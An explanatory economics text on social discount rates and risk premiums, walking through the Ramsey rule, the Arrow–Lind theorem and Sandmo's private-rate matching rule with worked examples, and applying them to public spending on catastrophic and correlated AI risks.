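# Social discount rates and risk premiums for catastrophic and correlated AI risks

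## What a discount rate and a risk premium measure

A social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a government marks down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. Governments need this rate for cost-benefit analysis, in which officials compare the lifetime benefits of a project, such as a railway, a vaccination programme or a flood barrier, with its cost. The results of public projects are uncertain, so officials must also decide whether uncertainty should count against a project. If it should, they apply a risk premium, either by adding to the discount rate or by reducing the expected benefit. A project that works as insurance can have a negative premium, which raises its value.

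Economists have disagreed about the size of this premium since the 1960s. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave the best-known argument for setting it at zero. They argued that the state can spread a project's risk across so many taxpayers that each one's share is negligible. The argument is weaker when a project tends to fail in years when taxpayers are already poor. This matters for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because the largest gains and losses people expect from it would affect whole societies at once.

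### Present value and the Ramsey rule

The present value of a future benefit is the sum that would be worth as much today. For an expected benefit B that arrives in t years, with a discount rate r,

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

*Discounting* (Gollier, 2024) shows how much this formula reduces the present value of distant payments. At a rate of 5%, a guaranteed payment of 100 is worth 95.24 today if it arrives in one year and 0.76 if it arrives in a century.

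One way to choose r is to copy the interest rate on safe loans, since the state could pay down its debt instead of building anything. Another is to derive r from a judgement about welfare. The standard derivation is the Ramsey rule, after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published on the subject in 1928:

r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts people's wellbeing merely because it comes later. Gollier sets it at zero, arguing that nobody deserves less weight for being born later. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the British Treasury, keeps it at 0.5%. The disagreement is moral, so market data cannot resolve it.

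The second term, μg, reflects the expectation that future people will be richer. An extra unit of consumption is worth less to a richer person. Its worth, called marginal utility, falls by μ per cent when consumption rises by one per cent. If consumption per person grows by g a year, marginal utility therefore falls by roughly μg a year.

Gollier illustrates μ with two people, John and Croesus, where Croesus consumes twice as much as John. A policy takes one dollar from John and gives x dollars to Croesus. If x would have to be at least four for you to accept the policy without knowing which of the two you were, your μ is 2, because doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter (2² = 4). An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles its consumption in about 35 years, so today's taxpayers are in John's position and people living then are in Croesus's. With a μ of 2, a dollar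 invested now should therefore return at least four dollars in 35 years, which is a rate of 4% a year.

Freeman and Groom prefer a lower μ of 1.25, at which a person with half the income of another receives 2.4 times the weight. They expect consumption to grow at 1.5%. With their δ of 0.5%, the rule gives

r = 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% = 2.375%

They then subtract half a percentage point for the chance of rare economic disasters, and settle on 2% after comparing the result with bond yields and other evidence. Both figures are risk-free rates, meaning discount rates for a benefit that is certain. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets a higher official rate of 3.5%, partly because it adds a percentage point for "catastrophic risk".

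Over long periods, a change of one percentage point in the discount rate has a large effect on present value. At 2.375%, a benefit of 100 in thirty years is worth 49 today. Adding a risk premium of one point lowers that to 37, and a premium of minus half a point raises it to 57.

### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

Suppose a person has an even chance of consuming 80 or 120 units next year. The average is 100, yet most people would rather have 100 for certain. Marginal utility again explains this preference, because the 20 units they may lose are worth more to them than the 20 they may gain.

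Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which wellbeing equals the natural logarithm of consumption and μ equals 1. The expected utility of the gamble is

½ ln 80 + ½ ln 120 ≈ 4.585

and the sure consumption with the same utility is the square root of 80 × 120, or about 98. This is the certainty equivalent of the gamble: the sure amount that is worth as much as the uncertain one. The risk premium is the difference between the average and the certainty equivalent, here about 2. For small risks a convenient approximation gives the same answer:

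premium ≈ ½ × μ × variance / consumption = ½ × 1 × 400 / 100 = 2

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and since both outcomes lie 20 away from 100, it is 400.

The approximation is built for ordinary fluctuations and badly understates the risk premium for large losses, so applying it to a catastrophe undervalues protection. *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a manual from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a household that consumes 100 in normal times and 10 after a flood, with a one-in-five chance of flooding and a μ of 1.2. Expected consumption is 82 and the certainty equivalent is 57.5, so the true premium is 24.5, while the approximation gives about 9.5. The household should be willing to give up 42.5 to eliminate the flood risk, more than twice the expected damage of 18.

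### Risks that move with everyone's income

A project rarely stands alone. It adds its gains and losses to an income that is itself uncertain, and the combination decides what the project is worth. For a project with uncertain benefit B, and a background income with average Y, the certainty equivalent is approximately

expected B − ½ μ × variance of B / Y − μ × covariance of B and income / Y

Covariance measures whether two quantities move together. For each possible outcome, the calculation multiplies the benefit's difference from its average by income's difference from its average, and then averages these products. A positive result means the project's benefit tends to be largest when income is high, and a negative one means it tends to be largest when income is low.

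The OECD manual works this through for a farmer who earns £4,000 in a year with a flood, which has a probability of 0.2, and £5,000 in a year without one. Flood defences would bring a net £350 in a flood year and cost £100 in any other, so their expected payoff is a loss of £10. In a flood year, income is £800 below its average and the payoff is £360 above its average. In other years, income is £200 above and the payoff is £90 below, which gives a covariance of −72,000. With μ equal to 1, the variance of the payoff reduces the value of the defences by £3.40 and the covariance adds £15. The defences are therefore worth a net £1.60 to the farmer, even though they lose money on average. They would not be worth buying at a μ of 0.8 or less, so the case for insurance depends on how risk-averse the buyer is as well as on the sign of the covariance.

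For a whole society, the variance and the covariance correspond to two kinds of risk. Idiosyncratic risk, such as a contractor going bankrupt or a tunnel crew hitting hard rock, is unrelated to how well off society turns out to be. Systematic risk, or correlated risk, moves with society's total consumption. A state can reduce idiosyncratic risk in two ways, but neither removes systematic risk.

Spreading divides one risk among many people. Suppose a thousand people, each consuming 100, share equally the gamble in which one person stood to win or lose 20, so that each now wins or loses 0.02. By the approximation above, the premium is two millionths of a unit per person and 0.002 in total, compared with 2 for a single bearer. The total shrinks because the variance of each share falls with the square of the number of people. Covariance falls only in proportion to that number, so a thousand people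 who each hold a thousandth of the project together bear all of its covariance.

Pooling combines many separate risks so that gains and losses partly cancel. A government with a hundred independent projects, each of which may gain or lose 20, faces a typical swing of only 2 per project. If all hundred projects fail in the same recession, the swing remains 20 per project.

Gollier concludes that a risk with no statistical link to total consumption should carry no premium, at least for a project that is small relative to the economy. Officials still have to estimate that link, which economists usually express as a consumption beta, a measure of how strongly a project's benefits move with total consumption.

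### Adjusting the benefit or the rate

When calculating a present value, officials can adjust for risk in either the benefit or the discount rate. For example, a benefit due in ten years might have an expected size of 100 and a certainty equivalent of 98. Officials can discount 98 at the risk-free rate of 2.375% or 100 at about 2.58%, and both give a present value of 77.5. In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom see no theoretical reason to prefer one method.

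A fixed deduction translates into a different premium at every date. If the same benefit had been due in one year, the matching rate would have been almost 4.5%. A constant premium of one point takes about 1% off a benefit due next year and about 25% off one due in thirty years, which makes sense only if the risk builds up steadily over time. *Risk in Public Sector Project Appraisal* therefore treats the two methods as equivalent only in special circumstances that are unlikely to hold. For a disaster that could happen in any year, or never, it is safer to work out what the project is worth in each possible future first, and then find the discount rate that gives the same answer.

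Gollier does this for an expected benefit of $1,000 due in a hundred years. He sets δ at zero and μ at 2, and assumes a 90% chance that consumption grows by 2.33% a year and a 10% chance that it shrinks by 1% a year. The Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 4.66% in the growing economy and −2% in the shrinking one. The table shows three projects that differ only in when they pay.

| Project | Benefit if consumption grows | Benefit if it shrinks | Present value | Implied rate | Premium (percentage points) |
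|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $1,000 | $1,000 | $747 | 0.29% | 0 |
| Pays most in decline | $500 | $5,500 | $4,068 | −1.40% | −1.69 |
| Pays most in growth | $1,100 | $100 | $83 | 2.49% | +2.20 |

The certain benefit is worth $747, and $739 of that comes from the one-in-ten chance of decline, in which people would be so poor that an extra dollar would matter more than seven times as much as it does today. The example is extreme because it lets a good or bad growth rate persist for a century. Large premiums, whether positive or negative, come from the possibility of disaster. When Gollier includes only ordinary yearly fluctuations, the premium on a claim to total consumption is just 0.18 percentage points.

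### Public decisions about AI

A government that appraises spending on AI has to decide whether to adjust for risk, and in which direction. The answer may differ between projects that bring benefits if AI succeeds, projects that limit a disaster that people survive, and projects that lower the chance of human extinction.

Public computing capacity, such as processors for universities and hospitals, is most valuable if AI turns out to be useful. If useful AI also makes the country richer, the benefits arrive when marginal utility is low, so the project should carry a positive risk premium. That premium should not cover the risk that the machines become obsolete. Freeman and Groom account for obsolescence, like fraud and over-optimistic forecasts, in the estimate of the benefit. A machine that would be worth 100, but has a 30% chance of becoming useless, has an expected benefit of 70 before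 any premium is applied.

Backup systems for payments or electricity, which would keep a society running after an AI-directed attack, resemble the farmer's flood defences. They cost money in most years and provide their benefits when people are poor. Freeman and Groom recommend a premium of −0.5% for public projects with this property. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism, but not AI. Their reasoning applies to AI only to the extent that the backups would keep working when the main systems fail.

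The analogy with insurance does not hold for extinction. A survivable disaster leaves poor people to whom an extra unit of consumption is worth a great deal, whereas extinction leaves no one to receive it. Research that lowers the chance of extinction raises the chance that there will be any future consumption, and the people who enjoy it need not be poor. Freeman and Groom point out in the annexes that the two dangers also push the risk-free rate in opposite directions. The risk that descendants will be poor is a reason to save more for them, which lowers the rate, while the risk that there will be no descendants is a reason to save less, which raises it. An official who adds a single allowance for "catastrophe" to the discount rate therefore has to know which of these risks it represents.

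All of these calculations assume that officials can list the possible futures and give each a probability, and that the project is small compared with total consumption. Freeman and Groom list catastrophic AI, nuclear war and asteroid strikes as cases where the probabilities may be unknowable, and they consider discounting useless in such cases. They also warn that analysts have often claimed probabilities were unknowable when they were only hard to estimate, and they advise the Treasury to accept that claim only in very limited cases.

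## How Arrow and Lind argued that the state can ignore risk, 1964–1970

In the 1960s, economists debated whether a government should discount its projects at the rates that private investors demand. Investors expect a higher return from a risky venture than from a safe bond. A benefit of £100 in thirty years is worth £41 today at a risk-free rate of 3%, but only £17 at a private rate of 6%. A government that uses the private rate will reject many dams and railways that it would build at the risk-free rate.

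### Hirshleifer against Samuelson and Vickrey

The economist Jack Hirshleifer wanted governments to use the private rate. His *Investment Decision Under Uncertainty* (1966) analysed investment using "state preference", the idea that the value of a pound depends on the circumstances in which it arrives. A farmer, for example, values a pound more in a drought than after a good harvest. If people can trade claims that pay only in a drought, or only after a good harvest, the prices of those claims show what a pound is worth in each case. Anyone can then value a project by multiplying its payment in each case by the matching price and adding the results. Two projects with the same payments in each case therefore have the same value, whether the state or a company owns them.

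Sandmo (1974), in *Discount Rates for Public Investment Under Uncertainty*, first published in 1972, describes the rule that follows from this view. The government should find a private industry whose risks resemble those of its project and use that industry's rate of return as its discount rate. The argument for the rule is efficiency. Suppose private water companies earn 6% on their reservoirs but the state requires only 3%. The state may then build a reservoir that returns 4%, using money and workers that could have earned 6% elsewhere at the same risk.

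In a London School of Economics working paper, Spackman (2025) acknowledges that this approach has intuitive appeal, since it can seem obvious that taxpayers should get as good a return from the state as from a pension fund. Spackman rejects the comparison because taxation has no counterpart in the market and its costs are almost wholly different in kind from those of raising money from shareholders.

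Hirshleifer's rule also depends on how well private markets share risk. An owner who has most of her savings in one reservoir company will want extra return for risks that would matter little to each owner if a thousand people shared them. The 6% she requires then overstates the cost of the risk to society, and the state has no reason to use that rate.

Paul Samuelson and William Vickrey took the opposite position in comments in the *American Economic Review* in May 1964. They argued that a government owns so many varied projects that unexpected losses on some offset unexpected gains on others, making the return on public investment as a whole almost certain. On this view, the state would pass up worthwhile projects if it applied the margin for risk that a private investor with a handful of projects needs.

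This argument relies on pooling, so it works only if the projects' results are largely unrelated. It also concerns the average return per project, but taxpayers bear the total, which can still vary widely.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Arrow and Lind's *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) supports the same conclusion as Samuelson and Vickrey for a different reason. Arrow and Lind accepted that individuals care about risk and that private investors are right to adjust for it. They noted that a person may value a risky asset at more or less than its expected value, depending on what else they own. They asked whether a government should make the same adjustment.

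Magill (1984), in *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, traces the theorem to a practical problem with Hirshleifer's method, which requires a market price for a pound in every possible circumstance. Real economies lack many of the necessary markets, so Arrow and Lind valued a government project by working out what each person's share would be worth to that person and adding up the results.

In their 1977 critique, *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, Foldes and Rees list the conditions under which the result holds. The government pays all the project's costs and collects all its benefits, then passes the net return to taxpayers by changing their taxes. That return is statistically independent of the income each taxpayer would have had without the project. Each person's share of the return shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

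Arrow and Lind gave a formal proof only for identical taxpayers, who have the same attitude to risk, the same tax rates and the same range of possible incomes. They said the result still holds for a mixed population if everyone's share becomes small enough. The theorem assumes that the government knows the probabilities, and that the value of an extra pound depends only on how much money people have. The second assumption fails if, for example, the event that ruins a project also injures people and changes what money can do for them.

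### The proof

Let V be the variance of the project's net return and n the number of taxpayers, each of whom receives 1/n of the return. The usual approximation for the risk premium is ½ × μ × variance / consumption, or ½ × A × variance if A is μ divided by consumption. Economists call A absolute risk aversion. It measures how strongly a person dislikes a gamble of a given size in pounds, and for a given μ it is lower for richer people.

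The variance of each person's share is V/n², since it falls with the square of the number of people. This gives

premium per taxpayer ≈ ½ A V / n²

and, after multiplying by the number of taxpayers,

total premium ≈ n × ½ A V / n² = ½ A V / n

As n grows, the total approaches zero.

The second line is the important one, because a small premium per person can still add up to a large total. A penny from each of 50 million people is half a million pounds. Gallagher and Snow, in *Evaluating uncertain public projects*, therefore treat the fall in the total premium as the decisive part of the argument.

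The result does not depend on the approximation. Suppose a taxpayer has an uncertain income Y and receives a fraction s of the project's return B. Expected utility is then

W(s) = E[U(Y + sB)]

where U is the utility of a given income and E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. The gain from a very small share depends on the slope of W where s is zero:

W′(0) = E[U′(Y) × B]

U′(Y) is marginal utility at income Y. If B and Y are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

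W′(0) = E[U′(Y)] × E[B]

A guaranteed payment of E[B] would give the same slope, so a taxpayer with a very small share values the project as if its average return were guaranteed. Any risk premium must therefore shrink faster than the share. When each of n taxpayers holds a share of 1/n, the sum of their premiums approaches zero as n grows. The proof works for any risk-averse taxpayer whose utility changes smoothly with income.

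Foldes and Rees offer a shorter proof that does not require taxpayers to be identical. A project benefits someone if it raises that person's expected utility. In each possible outcome, the change in utility equals the change in income multiplied by marginal utility at some income between the old and the new. As the population grows and each person's share shrinks, the two incomes get closer, so marginal utility approaches its value without the project. Because of independence, Foldes and Rees can then separate expected marginal utility from the expected change in income, as before. In a large enough population, a person gains from the project exactly when the expected change in their income is positive.

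### A dam with 50 million owners

Suppose a government is considering a dam with an expected net benefit of £100 million. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance, a measure of the typical distance from the average) of £1 billion. The country has 50 million taxpayers who each consume £25,000 a year, and μ is 2. Absolute risk aversion is therefore 2 / 25,000 = 0.00008, and

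total premium ≈ ½ × 0.00008 × (£1 billion)² / 50 million = £0.8 million

Each taxpayer typically gains or loses £20 on their share of the dam and would pay up to 1.6 pence to remove that uncertainty. The table shows what would happen if fewer people with the same consumption owned the dam.

| Number of owners | Typical gain or loss per owner | Premium per owner | Total premium | Value of the dam after the premium |
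|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | £20,000 | £16,000 | £800 million | −£700 million |
| 500,000 | £2,000 | £160 | £80 million | £20 million |
| 5 million | £200 | £1.60 | £8 million | £92 million |
| 50 million | £20 | £0.016 | £0.8 million | £99.2 million |

The approximation is normally unreliable for gains and losses as large as those in the top row, but here it happens to be exact if the dam has two equally likely results, £1 billion above the average and £1 billion below it.

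Arrow and Lind argued that a government need not demand the return that private owners would want from a risky project, because it can spread the risk over many more people. A dam can therefore be a good investment for a nation even if 50,000 private owners would be right to refuse to build it.

The premium still grows with the size of the project. If the standard deviation were £10 billion instead of £1 billion, the total premium would rise a hundredfold to £80 million, because it is proportional to the variance. If taxpayers were poorer, with consumption of £2,500 each, the premium on the original dam would rise to £8 million.

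No real population is infinite, so the premium never quite reaches zero. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, notes that Arrow and Lind proved their result by letting the number of taxpayers grow without limit. Gardner instead models taxpayers as a continuum, like the points on a line, so each person's share is negligible from the start and no limit is needed. A government that applies the result to a real country still has to check that its population is large enough for the project.

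### Why this is spreading and not pooling

In the passage Gardner quotes from their paper, Arrow and Lind insist that their result comes from spreading risk over many people, not from the government's ability to pool investments. The dam example shows why the distinction matters, because the calculation involves a single project and would give the same answer if the government had never built anything else.

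If the government builds a hundred such dams, all independent, pooling makes the average result more predictable, cutting the typical gain or loss per dam from £1 billion to £100 million. But the typical gain or loss on all the dams together is £10 billion. The total risk premium is £80 million, so the cost of risk is £0.8 million per dam, the same as when the government built only one.

This is consistent with the ordinary advice to investors, who reduce their risk by holding shares in many companies. An investor with a fixed sum who buys into more companies buys a smaller piece of each, and other investors own the rest, so each company's risk is spread over more people. A government that keeps adding whole projects to its holdings gets no such benefit unless it also has many taxpayers to share them.

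Magill also compares the Arrow–Lind theorem to the arbitrage theory of asset pricing, which the economist Stephen Ross published in 1976. In Ross's theory, risks specific to one asset disappear as the number of assets grows, much as the project's own risk disappears in the Arrow–Lind theorem as the number of people sharing it grows. Systematic risk remains in both cases.

The relationship between projects matters if they tend to fail together. Suppose all hundred dams depend on the same river system and rainfall, so that they all do well or all do badly. The typical gain or loss is then £100 billion, or £2,000 per taxpayer, and the total premium is £8 billion, or £80 million per dam. A government that appraised each dam separately and ignored the other ninety-nine would put the premium at £0.8 million per dam. It would be wrongly assuming that each dam's returns are independent of taxpayers'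 other income, which includes their returns from the other dams.

A large company can also divide its risk among many shareholders, but Arrow and Lind held that financial markets do not share risk efficiently. *Concluding remarks*, a later commentary on their theorem, endorses this view. Some kinds of insurance do not exist. Others suffer from adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy, or from moral hazard, where insured people take less care. As a result, a limited number of stakeholders keep part of a private project's risk, which makes the risk costly even when it is unrelated to how the economy performs. The commentary adds that the public sector has frictions of its own, so the state's advantage over private companies is a matter of degree.

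### What the independence assumption does

The proof uses independence to replace the average of U′(Y) × B with the product of the two averages. The average of the product is smaller than the product of the averages if the dam pays most when people are rich, and larger if it pays most when they are poor. Increasing the population does not remove this difference, because it affects the value of even the smallest share.

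Magill extends the theorem to cover such cases. As each person's share shrinks, the project's own variance ceases to matter, and what remains is the link between the project and that person's income. The total value of the project then approaches

expected return − average premium for dependence on income

The risk premium is zero if the project's returns are independent of everyone's income, which gives Arrow and Lind's result. Otherwise, the premium has the same sign as the correlation between the returns and people's incomes. A finite number of exceptions doesn't change the premium, because they make up a zero share of an infinite population.

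Magill then supposes that the project and people's incomes both respond to a common cause, such as the business cycle. Greater volatility makes the project worth less if it does well in booms, but worth more if it does well in slumps, because it then better protects people against the fall in their incomes. This holds even though each person owns only a tiny part of the project.

The extension also covers people with different incomes and attitudes to risk. The value of a share to each person can be measured as the most he or she would pay to acquire it or the least he or she would accept to give it up. When only a few people share a project, and some gain while others lose, one measure can give a positive total and the other a negative one. With enough people the totals agree, so a government can use either. Magill concedes that this analysis is purely static and does not account for how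 risks develop over time.

Another of Magill's examples shows that independence is not enough. Suppose a project is everyone's only source of income, and people have logarithmic utility. Their other income is always zero, so it is independent of the project, yet the theorem fails. If the natural logarithm of the return follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the certainty equivalent is about 88% of the expected return, however many people share it. When the population doubles, each person's risk halves, but so does their income. Absolute risk aversion (A) therefore doubles along with n, so the premium ½AV/n does not fall. Spreading works for a dam because 50 million people can each absorb a £20 loss from income they earn elsewhere.

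Foldes and Rees found that the tax system can break independence even when a project's return is unrelated to anyone's earnings. In Arrow and Lind's model, taxpayers receive fixed shares of the return. A real government might instead use the dam's expected £100 million to cut the rate of income tax. The country's total income is £1.25 trillion, so the cut would be 0.008 percentage points, worth £2 to someone who earns £25,000. A builder with an even chance of earning £20,000 or £30,000 would save £1.60 in a bad year and £2.40 in a good one. The average is still £2, but with a μ of 2 the builder values a pound 2.25 times as much in the bad year, so the uncertain saving is worth only about £1.85.

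The shortfall of 15 pence is much larger than the 1.6 pence that each taxpayer would pay to avoid the dam's own risk. It also shrinks only in proportion to the builder's share, so if a fixed fraction of taxpayers are in the same position, the total shortfall does not disappear as the population grows.

Foldes and Rees suspect that independence seemed more plausible than it should have because the formal proof assumed identical taxpayers. Among identical people, the choice between fixed shares and an income tax cut makes no essential difference to whether they gain. Once people differ, the simplest way to restore independence is to assume that the government neither taxes the project's benefits nor keeps any of them to finance its spending. An irrigation scheme violates this assumption if it raises farmers' taxable incomes. These complications can sometimes favor public projects. If taxes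 make a project's benefits move in the opposite direction to people's disposable incomes, the theorem undervalues the project.

### The discount rate and the limits Arrow and Lind stated

Arrow and Lind concluded that when the public bears the risk of an investment, the government should ignore uncertainty, including when it chooses a discount rate. In practice, this means discounting the expected return at the risk-free rate. If their assumptions were true, this would cause only a small error for the dam, where the risk premium is 0.8% of the expected benefit. If that benefit arrived in thirty years, deducting the premium would be equivalent to adding about 0.03 percentage points to a discount rate of 3%. A private investor who used 6% instead of 3% for the same project would cut its present value by more than half.

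Foldes and Rees point out that the theorem, if it applied generally, would justify a larger public sector, because many projects that fail at a private discount rate pass at a riskless one. It would also give the state a reason to take part in private investments whenever this would spread their risks over more people.

Arrow and Lind acknowledged that not every public project meets their conditions, because governments do not in practice collect all the benefits of their projects and compensate all the losses. They also recognised that some projects insure people against risks they already face, while others expose them to new ones. Where individuals bear the gains and losses directly, Arrow and Lind thought it "appropriate to discount for risk as would these individuals". This exception is substantial. For example, spreading the cost of a dam across taxpayers does not spread the danger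 of a flood, which still falls on the residents below it.

Geddes, in *Comment*, a short response to research on public infrastructure, describes the wider dispute over public and private risk as a stalemate, with Arrow and Lind's contribution perhaps having the most lasting effect. Their theorem did not settle the disagreement with Hirshleifer. Spackman reads it as a reply to him that covers only non-systematic risk. Some of the return on a private reservoir may compensate its owners for risks they have failed to spread, and the theorem gives the state a good reason to leave that part out of its discount rate. The rest may compensate them for losses that come when everyone is poorer, and a government cannot remove that risk by spreading the losses among 50 million taxpayers.

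## Sandmo's case for matching private risk margins, 1972

The Norwegian economist Agnar Sandmo defended Hirshleifer's rule two years after Arrow and Lind published their theorem. Sandmo held that every type of public investment has a private industry with highly correlated returns, so the government can use the same risk margin, or extra return, that investors in that industry demand (quoted in Ahsan and Tsigaris, *Measuring the Social Discount Rate under Uncertainty*, 2002). Under the rule, a state power station would have the same discount rate as private power companies, and a state forest the same rate as private forestry.

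### An economy of farmers

In the Oslo University memorandum *Social Discount Rates Under Uncertainty*, Lund (1988) re-examines and extends Sandmo's set-up, calling it the "farm" model. A small farm economy with invented numbers shows how the matching rule works and what the rule requires of the stock market.

Suppose each household lives off its own farm, whose harvest depends on the weather. This year each farmer decides how much to invest in drainage and seed, and next year she consumes what the farm yields. She can also lend or borrow at a risk-free rate of 3%. The government can tax all the farmers to run a public farm and divide its harvest equally among them.

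An extra pound of investment costs the farmer some consumption now and returns an uncertain amount R next year. She keeps investing until the cost and the expected gain are equal:

U′(C₀) = θ E[U′(C₁) × R]

C₀ and C₁ are her consumption this year and next, U′ is marginal utility, and θ is a number slightly below one that gives next year's wellbeing less weight. In *Kalkulasjonsrente og usikkerhet*, a Norwegian lecture on discount rates and uncertainty, Lund (2017) rearranges this condition into a required return:

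E[R] = R_f − cov(U′(C₁), R) / E[U′(C₁)]

R_f is what a pound lent at the risk-free rate pays back, here 1.03. If the investment pays most when the farmer is rich, and her marginal utility is therefore low, the covariance is negative. The minus sign turns it into an addition to the required return. For small risks that addition is roughly μ × correlation × standard deviation of the return × standard deviation of consumption (in per cent).

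The public farm has to meet a similar condition. With n taxpayers, each pays 1/n of a pound and receives 1/n of the return, so n cancels out. The government should expand the farm until the expected return on the last pound, E[R_G], has fallen to

E[R_G] = R_f − average over taxpayers of cov(U′(C₁), R_G) / E[U′(C₁)]

The premium therefore depends on how the public farm's harvest moves with the taxpayers' own consumption.

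Suppose μ is 2, the risk-free rate is 3% throughout, and the standard deviation is 10% for each farmer's consumption and 20% for the return on an extra pound invested in any farm. If a farmer lives entirely off her own land, her consumption has a correlation of 1 with her farm's return. Her risk premium is 2 × 1 × 0.20 × 0.10, or four percentage points, so she requires a return of 7%. With a stock market, farmers can swap shares until each owns a small piece of every farm. The table gives the required return in each case.

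| Weather | Private farm, no stock market | Private farm, with a stock market | Public farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Partly shared (any two farms have a correlation of 0.5) | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Entirely local | 7% | 3% | 3% |

Swapping shares does not reduce investors' risk when the weather is the same everywhere, because every farm has a bad year at once. When the weather is entirely local, good and bad harvests cancel out, and investors stop demanding a risk premium.

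With a working stock market, private and public farms need the same return whatever the weather, so the government can copy the private rate. Without one, a farmer requires a higher return because of the risk of local storms, which taxpayers as a group would hardly notice. A government that copied her 7% would invest too little unless the whole country shared the same weather. Sandmo's rule therefore depends on how closely real stock markets resemble an ideal one, which he called "of course an empirical question" (quoted in Ahsan and Tsigaris).

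Officials also need a private project whose returns vary as much as the public project's, not just at the same time. Suppose the public farm is irrigated, so its return rises and falls exactly in step with those of the private farms but only half as far. Its premium should then be half as large, even though the correlation is perfect. Similarly, if a company has borrowed half its capital at a safe rate, its shares swing about twice as much as its underlying business. Officials should use the combined return on shares and debt, because the return on the shares alone would overstate the risk of the business.

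### Power stations and the dam

Foldes and Rees considered independence unrealistic for infrastructure and "basic" industries, whose returns are highly correlated with national income. For example, when factories close in a recession, a public power station sells less electricity at a lower price. The recession also reduces private stations' revenue, wages and the value of pensions. Taxpayers are exposed to this risk before the state builds anything, and the public station adds to it. Dividing the station among more taxpayers reduces the added loss to each but increases the number of people who share it.

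Lund shows that the required return stays the same if a project's return is multiplied by a random factor that averages one and is independent of everything else in the economy. For a power station, if electricity prices follow the economy but turbine faults do not, only the uncertainty about prices should affect the discount rate.

The same reasoning applies to the £100 million dam with 50 million owners, whose total risk premium was only £0.8 million when its returns were independent. Suppose instead that the dam's return has a correlation of 0.5 with income per head, and that income has a standard deviation of 2%, or £500 per person. There is then a further premium:

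μ × correlation × standard deviation of the dam × standard deviation of income (in per cent) = 2 × 0.5 × £1 billion × 0.02 = £20 million

This is 25 times the earlier premium, or 40 pence per taxpayer compared with 1.6 pence for the dam's own risk. The total stays at £20 million however many taxpayers share it.

| Number of owners | Premium for the dam's own risk | Premium for its link with income | Value of the dam after both |
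|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | £800 million | £20 million | −£720 million |
| 500,000 | £80 million | £20 million | £0 |
| 5 million | £8 million | £20 million | £72 million |
| 50 million | £0.8 million | £20 million | £79.2 million |
| 500 million | £0.08 million | £20 million | £79.9 million |

The dam is still worth building for a large population, so Sandmo's objection does not rule out risky public projects. But with 50 million owners, a correlation with income of just 0.02 would double the original premium. If the correlation were −0.5, perhaps because the dam stores water for droughts that ruin harvests, the £20 million would be added to the dam's value, making it worth £119.2 million.

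A standard deviation of 2% is reasonable for income a year ahead, but too small for the distant future. If income were subject to independent, permanent shocks of that size every year, its standard deviation in thirty years would be about 11%. A dam whose benefits came then, with the same correlation of 0.5, would have a risk premium of about £110 million, more than its expected benefit.

### Where Sandmo parts from Arrow and Lind

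If a project's returns are uncorrelated with people's other income, Sandmo's reasoning and Arrow and Lind's lead to the same risk-free discount rate. Arrow and Lind acknowledged that if the returns rise with the rest of national income, one must still ask whether the correlation "is so high as to invalidate the previous result". Ahsan and Tsigaris add that Arrow and Lind accepted much of Hirshleifer's point that cheap public borrowing can take money from private investments with a greater market value.

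The remaining disagreement was largely about how many public projects are close to independent. Sandmo thought Hirshleifer's view was more plausible for the modern economies of Europe and the United States. The economist Mark Pauly had taken a similar position in March 1970, three months before Arrow and Lind's article appeared. He saw little reason to expect public investment to be less correlated with the economy than comparable private investment. Pauly also pointed out that the interest on government bonds is only part of a public project's cost, because taxpayers bear the project's risk even when bondholders receive a fixed payment.

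Ahsan and Tsigaris tried to settle the question with American data for 1950–2000. Since few public works earn money directly, they used tax revenue as a stand-in for the state's return, reasoning that better roads and schools raise wages and profits, and therefore tax revenue. They compared the growth of this revenue with earnings growth at the large companies in the S&P 500 index. If tax revenue were as risky as shares, the gap between the two growth rates should be unrelated to economic growth.

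They found that the premium on tax revenue was small compared with the premium on shares, and concluded that using the risk-free rate would cause only a minor error. They argued that the premium is small because the state has a claim on wages and small businesses as well as on large companies, which makes its income more diversified than anything an investor can buy.

This is the best evidence here for Arrow and Lind's conclusion, but it covers the tax system as a whole. A power station's revenue may follow the economy much more closely than total tax receipts do. The method also leaves out benefits that never reach the treasury, such as shorter journeys or prevented floods. Officials can use the result as a starting point for an ordinary mix of public spending but would still need to estimate the covariance of any large project.

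### Whether private margins measure the right risk

Even if a public project deserves a risk premium, the margin that private investors charge may be the wrong size, partly because of taxes. Suppose a company pays 25% tax on its profits and its investors want 6% after tax. It has to earn 8% before tax. If the risk-free rate is 3%, the company's margin over that rate is five points before tax and three points after, and the two-point difference is due to tax rather than risk.

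The rate a government should use depends on what its project displaces. If the project takes money from a private investment, society loses the full 8%, including the part that would have gone to the treasury. If it takes money that people would otherwise spend, the government should use the 6% that would persuade them to save it. A project that displaces equal amounts of each should earn 7%. Some governments base their rates on what private capital would have earned, an approach called social opportunity cost. Spackman (2018) names New Zealand and the federal governments of Australia and Canada as the main examples.

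Moszoro (2023) cites a 1977 argument that governments should apply lower discount rates to public projects that complement private investment than to those that replace it. A public port that makes nearby factories more profitable would get a lower rate than a public factory that competes with them. The lower rate would partly offset other policies that discourage private investment. Because this reduction is unrelated to the port's risk, officials who include it in a "risk-adjusted" rate will find it hard to tell later what the adjustment was for.

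Missing markets are harder to correct for than taxes. Lund notes that only a minority of the population trades securities and that nobody knows whether market prices reflect what everyone else would pay to avoid a risk. The private margin can be too high, as in the farm example, where investors demand a premium for local risks they have been unable to share. The market margin may also be too low for taxpayers if most of them lack the secure jobs that shareholders have, because a recession then hurts them more.

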